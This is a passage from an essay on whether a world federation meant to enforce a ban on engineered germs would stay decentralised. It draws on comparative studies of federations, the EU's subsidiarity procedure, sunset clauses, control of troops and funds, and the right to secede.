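| Design | Refuge | Leverage | Competition | Learning | Independent failure | Could it stop a germ that anyone can make? |
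|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's league of states | Kept, and stronger if states admit people in mortal danger | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | No, because it cannot compel a member |
| Deudney's union | Kept, except from the common restraints | Kept, and members can withhold their forces from the union | Kept, except in weapons | Kept | Mostly kept | Only if every member cooperates |
| Pogge's dispersed sovereignty | Partly kept, because other levels can shelter victims | Spread over several levels | Kept between units of the same kind | Kept | Kept while the levels check one another | Only if one level has the last word |
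| The Ostroms' polycentric governance | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept if the centres really act independently | Unlikely, because one careless centre is enough |
| Frey and Eichenberger's overlapping jurisdictions | Kept | Stronger, because people can switch without moving | Stronger | Kept | Kept for each task separately | Not if laboratories can choose their inspectors |
| Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago | Guaranteed between communities, absent from the centre | Strong over communities for people whom others want, absent over the centre | Strong between communities | Kept, though communities may shut out ideas | Kept for communities, lost for the centre | Possibly, if the centre may inspect every community |

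## Would a world federation stay decentralised?

A federal design protects people only while the centre stays within its limits, and Somin doubts that a world government would do so. In his Cato Institute article, he argues that central governments in federations tend to gain power over time, citing the United States, Canada and Australia. He thinks constitutional limits give way in crises that seem to demand central control, and that in calmer times politicians defend regional powers mainly when it suits their party. But he concedes that federalism has often kept countries less centralised than they would otherwise have been.

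### What happened to eleven federations

Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, followed Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States from their founding to 2010. At ten-year intervals, they scored control of 22 policy fields, from schools to defence, on a scale from 1 (only the central government had control) to 7 (only the states, provinces or cantons did). They scored making laws separately from carrying them out, and added five measures of financial independence.

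Somin is right that power has generally moved towards the central government. Every change in lawmaking power in Australia and Switzerland favoured the centre, as did 89 per cent of those in the United States. By 2010 five of the six federations scored about 3 for lawmaking, meaning that the central government predominated. Regions kept the most control over schools and policing.

But Canada, one of Somin's three examples, has decentralised. It began as the most centralised of the four federations founded before the First World War and is now the least centralised of all six. Crises also explain less than he suggests. Some wars and slumps brought bursts of centralisation, but many steps came without any crisis, and governments sometimes undid wartime changes. More than three quarters of the changes in lawmaking moved a score by only one point.

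Regional governments can lose this power and still do much of a country's public spending. State and local governments did about two thirds of public spending in the United States in 1902 and do a little under half today. The equivalent share is roughly 60 per cent in Switzerland and 70 per cent in Canada. By this measure the Swiss cantons look very independent, but they increasingly spend their money on carrying out federal laws, so they have less to learn from one another than their budgets suggest.

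In *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2023) scored five federations that have also had authoritarian governments (Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan) up to 2020. All five centralised lawmaking over their whole history, though the centre's control of policy loosened somewhat in each after 1970. Argentina's average score for lawmaking fell from 4.79 in 1862 to 2.41 in 2020, or about one point every 66 years. At that rate, a world federation's regions would keep much of their power for several generations.

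Regions could also lose this kind of autonomy suddenly when authoritarian rulers took over. These rulers often abolished the regions' elected governments, and the autonomy score typically dropped from 7 to 1. It usually rose again when democracy returned. Dictators did not always centralise policy, however, and Argentina's rulers of 1955–57 returned some policy powers to the provinces.

All eleven of these federations survived. Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up in the early 1990s, and the West Indies Federation lasted only from 1958 to 1962. If federations that loosen too much tend to disappear, a study of the survivors alone will make centralisation look more inevitable than it is.

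### How the centre gains power

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. In 1942 Australia's federal government took over income tax to pay for the war, and the states have never got it back. Canada's provinces gave up their income taxes during the same war, but Quebec introduced its own in 1954 and the federal government lowered its tax there to accommodate it. A central government can also use an emergency to replace regional governments. Argentina's presidents could take over a province this way, and for a long time they did so for political reasons.

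Once a central government has more money than it needs for its own tasks, it can offer regions grants with conditions. Dardanelli and colleagues found this sequence in Australia and the United States. In 1984, for example, Congress threatened to withhold part of the federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. By 1988 every state had complied, without Congress imposing a drinking age itself.

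Courts strongly influence whether a federation stays decentralised, especially in Australia, Canada and the United States. In 1942 the US Supreme Court let the federal government penalise an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, although he meant to use the extra wheat on his own farm. The judges reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would affect trade between states. A world court could use the same reasoning to let a world government regulate local activities that together affect other regions.

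Until 1949, Canada's final court was a committee of judges in London who did not depend on the government in Ottawa. They often sided with the provinces, and in 1937 they struck down a federal unemployment insurance scheme. A world federation could not have a court like this, because every judge would live under the authority whose powers were in dispute. It could let the regions choose the judges, which would help for as long as the regions stayed independent.

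The evidence on political parties is weaker. Left-wing parties centralise somewhat more often, but right-wing parties rarely give much power back. Countries with strong national parties don't reliably centralise more than others. Voters' expectations seem to matter more. Germans tend to want the same policies everywhere, while many Canadians want their province to set its own.

Several provisions that founders might rely on to prevent centralisation made little difference. In Australia, Switzerland and the United States, the regions hold every power that the constitution doesn't assign to the centre, and all three countries centralised heavily. Australia and Switzerland also require a referendum to amend the constitution. Canada's provinces lack these residual powers, yet Canada centralised less than any of the three. Dardanelli and colleagues attribute this mainly to Quebec, whose people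 largely see themselves as a nation, and to the small number of large provinces with strong governments and loyal citizens.

A world federation should face less pressure for uniform policy than the United States did, because most people feel far more attached to their own country than to humanity as a political body, and few Portuguese expect to have the same pensions as Koreans. But diversity does not guarantee decentralisation. Nigeria has hundreds of ethnic groups and still centralised considerably.

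### A federation without outsiders

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that politicians agree to form a federation when they face a military or diplomatic threat from outside, or want to pose one. The American states joined together in 1787 with British troops still in forts on their territory. If outside threats also hold federations together, a world federation would be in an unusual position, because nobody would be outside it. (Riker himself thought that how centralised a federation stays depends largely on its parties.)

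A lack of enemies might loosen a world federation. Regions would have less reason to pay for a common army or to tolerate common rules they disliked. Yugoslavia fell apart soon after the Cold War ended, though debt and nationalism were major causes. On this view, the main danger is that the federation would become too weak to inspect anyone.

But outsiders also help regions resist. East Pakistan became Bangladesh in 1971 after India's army defeated Pakistan's. Biafra, which tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, got much less foreign help and lost. A region that rebelled against a world government could expect no help from a foreign army. Rulers now also have a reason to settle quarrels with their regions, because a rival state might exploit them. A world government would have no rival states, so it would lose that reason.

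Both arguments may be right about different tasks. Regions would probably keep control of schools and pensions, since no enemy would be pushing them to pool their resources. But the threat from dangerous weapons never goes away. Engineered germs could create a permanent pressure to centralise, as a foreign enemy does in Riker's account, and a central government that existed because of that danger would have a strong incentive to keep people afraid of it. A world federation might therefore leave most matters to the regions but control weapons very strictly, and its leaders could extend that control by persuading people that other things counted as weapons.

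### The European Union's yellow cards

The European Union has the most developed procedure for enforcing subsidiarity. According to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. Each of the 27 national parliaments has two votes. If the objections represent a third of the votes, or a quarter for laws on justice and policing, they trigger a "yellow card" and the Commission has to review its proposal. The Commission may still keep the proposal if it explains why.

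Parliaments have shown only three yellow cards since the procedure began in 2009:

- In 2012 they objected to a law on the right to strike. The Commission denied that the law breached subsidiarity but withdrew it, because it was unlikely to win enough support anyway.
- In 2013 they objected to a European public prosecutor. The Commission kept its proposal, and in 2017 twenty countries went ahead without the others.
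- In 2016 fourteen parliamentary chambers in eleven countries, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, objected to new rules for workers whom companies send abroad temporarily. The Commission kept this proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

An "orange card" needs a majority of national parliaments' votes and makes it easier for governments or the European Parliament to stop a proposed law. National parliaments have never issued one. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts 577 objections and similar opinions since 2009, and finds little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response. Two disputes reached the EU's court, which found no breach in either.

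This is a poor record, but it doesn't prove that the Union takes on too much, since many of the objections may have been wrong and governments can also defend their interests when they vote on laws. The obvious weakness is that the Commission judges complaints about its own proposals. Committees of national parliaments have asked for a lower "yellow card" threshold, but the Commission opposes this, saying it would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

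The case of the public prosecutor is more encouraging, because countries that disliked the plan could stay out of it, which protected them better than any review. A world authority could also let countries opt out of most tasks, though not out of a ban on engineered germs.

The same European Parliament resolution is also relevant to Somin's point about crises. It objects to the Commission's use of an emergency treaty clause as the legal basis for an €800 billion defence plan. The clause lets governments act without the Parliament's participation.

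### Expiry dates, money and soldiers

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Switzerland's federal income tax began as a wartime levy, and the government may still collect it only until a date set in the constitution. Voters have kept extending the date, most recently in 2018, when they moved it to 2035. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it.

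Sunset clauses work better when renewal needs the agreement of people who might refuse. In March 2020, several surveillance powers that Congress granted after the September 2001 attacks expired because members could not agree on terms for extending them. A world authority's monitoring powers could likewise lapse unless most regions voted to keep them.

An expiry date for the ban itself would be riskier. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. If a ban on deadly germs came up for renewal every 25 years, a few large regions could demand favours for their votes, and laboratories could prepare for the day it might end.

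Regions could also control the authority's money. Under the first US constitution, Congress could only ask the states for funds. It requested $8 million for 1782 and had received less than $1.5 million by the start of 1784. This restrained the central government but left the country unable to pay its soldiers or its debts. A world inspectorate with the same shortage of funds might have to close laboratories it was supposed to monitor, or stop monitoring them.

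Control over soldiers is the more powerful safeguard, and it has the same drawback. United Nations peacekeepers belong to national armies, and governments can bring them home. In April 1994, after militants in the Rwandan army killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops from Rwanda, and the Security Council then cut the force from about 2,500 to 270 while the genocide was under way. Regional forces can also protect regional misrule. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. The students were able to attend after President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in the army.

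If the regions held all the soldiers, the centre could not tyrannise them, but it also could not enforce its ban against a region that refused to comply. If the centre had enough force to beat any one region but not several together, it could act against a single violator and would still need general consent. That seems the best compromise, but it would be hard to maintain because a centre that defeated one region could take its weapons.

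### The right to leave

A member can leave the European Union under Article 50 of its main treaty without giving a reason. The treaties stop applying to it within two years of its giving notice, unless everyone agrees to an extension. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. Nobody threatened it with force, and its parliament can again make its own laws on farming or immigration. But Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods because it has an open border with the Republic of Ireland. Even a peaceful exit tends to be incomplete where one side's rules affect the other.

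Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it needed to wait only the one remaining day. It tested its first bomb less than four years later. The right to leave thus made the treaty fail in the case that mattered most, since a country that wants nuclear weapons has the strongest reason to withdraw.

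The threat of leaving can also restrain a central government, even if no one leaves. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in its 1995 referendum. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a province could not leave unilaterally, but that the rest of the country would have to negotiate if a clear majority voted to leave. Alberta held its own vote in October 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026) reports that about 75 per cent chose to stay and just under 25 per cent wanted a binding referendum on leaving. The premier ruled out another vote while she is in office and asked separatists to give the federal government another chance.

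In Nigeria and Pakistan, attempts to secede led to war, and Dardanelli and colleagues think the wars helped the central government gain power. A threat to secede seems to restrain a government that would let the region go, but harden one that would fight to keep it. A world authority could not let a region leave its ban on germs, so on that issue it would have to act more like Nigeria than Canada.

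### Why a mediocre exit can hurt everyone

The political scientist Jenna Bednar gives a further reason to worry about exit in *Valuing Exit Options* (2006). Members of a federation, she notes, are always tempted to cheat. Each state in a common market, for example, would like to protect its own industries while selling freely to the others. Members cannot observe cheating exactly, so they punish one another by breaking the rules in return when the signs look bad enough. This hurts them all, but without the fear of it they would cheat much more, and in her basic model halving the punishment doubles the cheating.

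A member that can leave may do so rather than endure a punishment. Suppose membership is worth 100 in normal times and 60 when a punishment begins. Milder punishments could raise the second value to at most 75, but members would then cheat more, and membership in normal times would be worth only 85.

| What leaving is worth | What happens | What each member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 | Nobody leaves, even during a punishment | 100 |
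| 60 to 75 | Members make punishments milder to stop anyone leaving, and cheat more | 85 to 100 |
| 75 to 100 | No punishment is mild enough, so the union fails | 75 to 100, the value of being outside |
| More than 100 | Members are better off apart | More than 100 |

If leaving is worth 80, each member ends up with 80, when each would have had 100 if none could leave. In the exit game, a citizen with somewhere else to go got better treatment from her government. Here the members enforce the rules on one another, and when they all have somewhere else to go, none can credibly promise to put up with a punishment that harms it. Bednar therefore advises governments to make leaving as unattractive as possible if they would do better in a thriving union than outside it.

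This is good advice for a union that works, but the model leaves out the danger Somin fears, that a ruler could capture the centre. Suppose leaving is worth 70, the right to leave therefore lowers the value of membership from 100 to about 90, and a tyrant would reduce it to 20. The right then leaves members 10 worse off while the centre governs well and 50 better off while it governs badly. If they could rejoin afterwards, the right would be worth having only if the centre governed badly more than one sixth of the time.

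That is a reasonable way to think about a common market, where a little more cheating makes goods slightly more expensive, but the same increase could be fatal under a ban on a germ that could kill billions. Bednar's argument is therefore most persuasive about the core prohibition, and much less so about everything else a federation does.

### Partial ways out

The most promising compromise would let regions leave everything except the core prohibition. When Britain left the European Union, it also left Euratom's inspection system, but it made new agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency so that international inspections could continue. A region that left a world federation could likewise run its own courts, taxes and borders while inspectors still visited its laboratories. It could again take in refugees from the federation, and other regions could learn from its policies.

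A region that left would still be subject to the inspectors. It might also lose its say over them, much as Norway applies many EU laws on which it has no vote, though a constitution could let regions that had left keep their votes on the prohibition alone. Somebody would also have to decide what the prohibition covered, and a court that reasoned like the American judges in the wheat case could extend it to almost everything. A fixed list of banned materials, which the centre could extend only with most regions' consent, would make this harder. It would also make the authority slower to ban a new danger, and Bostrom thinks governments might have only days to act.

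Under a general right to leave, a long notice period could meet part of Bednar's objection. If leaving took five years, no member could use it to avoid a two-year punishment, but people could still hope to escape a tyranny that might last for decades. But a tyrant would have five years to arrest whoever had given notice, and once the notice ran out, the ban would still no longer cover the member that left.

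Another idea is to require a country that leaves to return what it gained as a member. Governments have discussed this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to stop countries from importing reactors for peaceful use and then withdrawing to make bombs. It could work for plutonium if someone could enforce it, but not for a germ that people can make from ordinary supplies, because a country can't return knowledge.

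Regions could also be allowed to leave only as a group, so that no single region could become a haven for people who wanted the weapon. If seven of ten regions voted to dissolve the authority, it would end everywhere. But this rule would not protect a few regions if the authority mistreated only them, and dissolving the authority would end the ban as well as the tyranny. A tyrant who controlled four regions could also block the vote.
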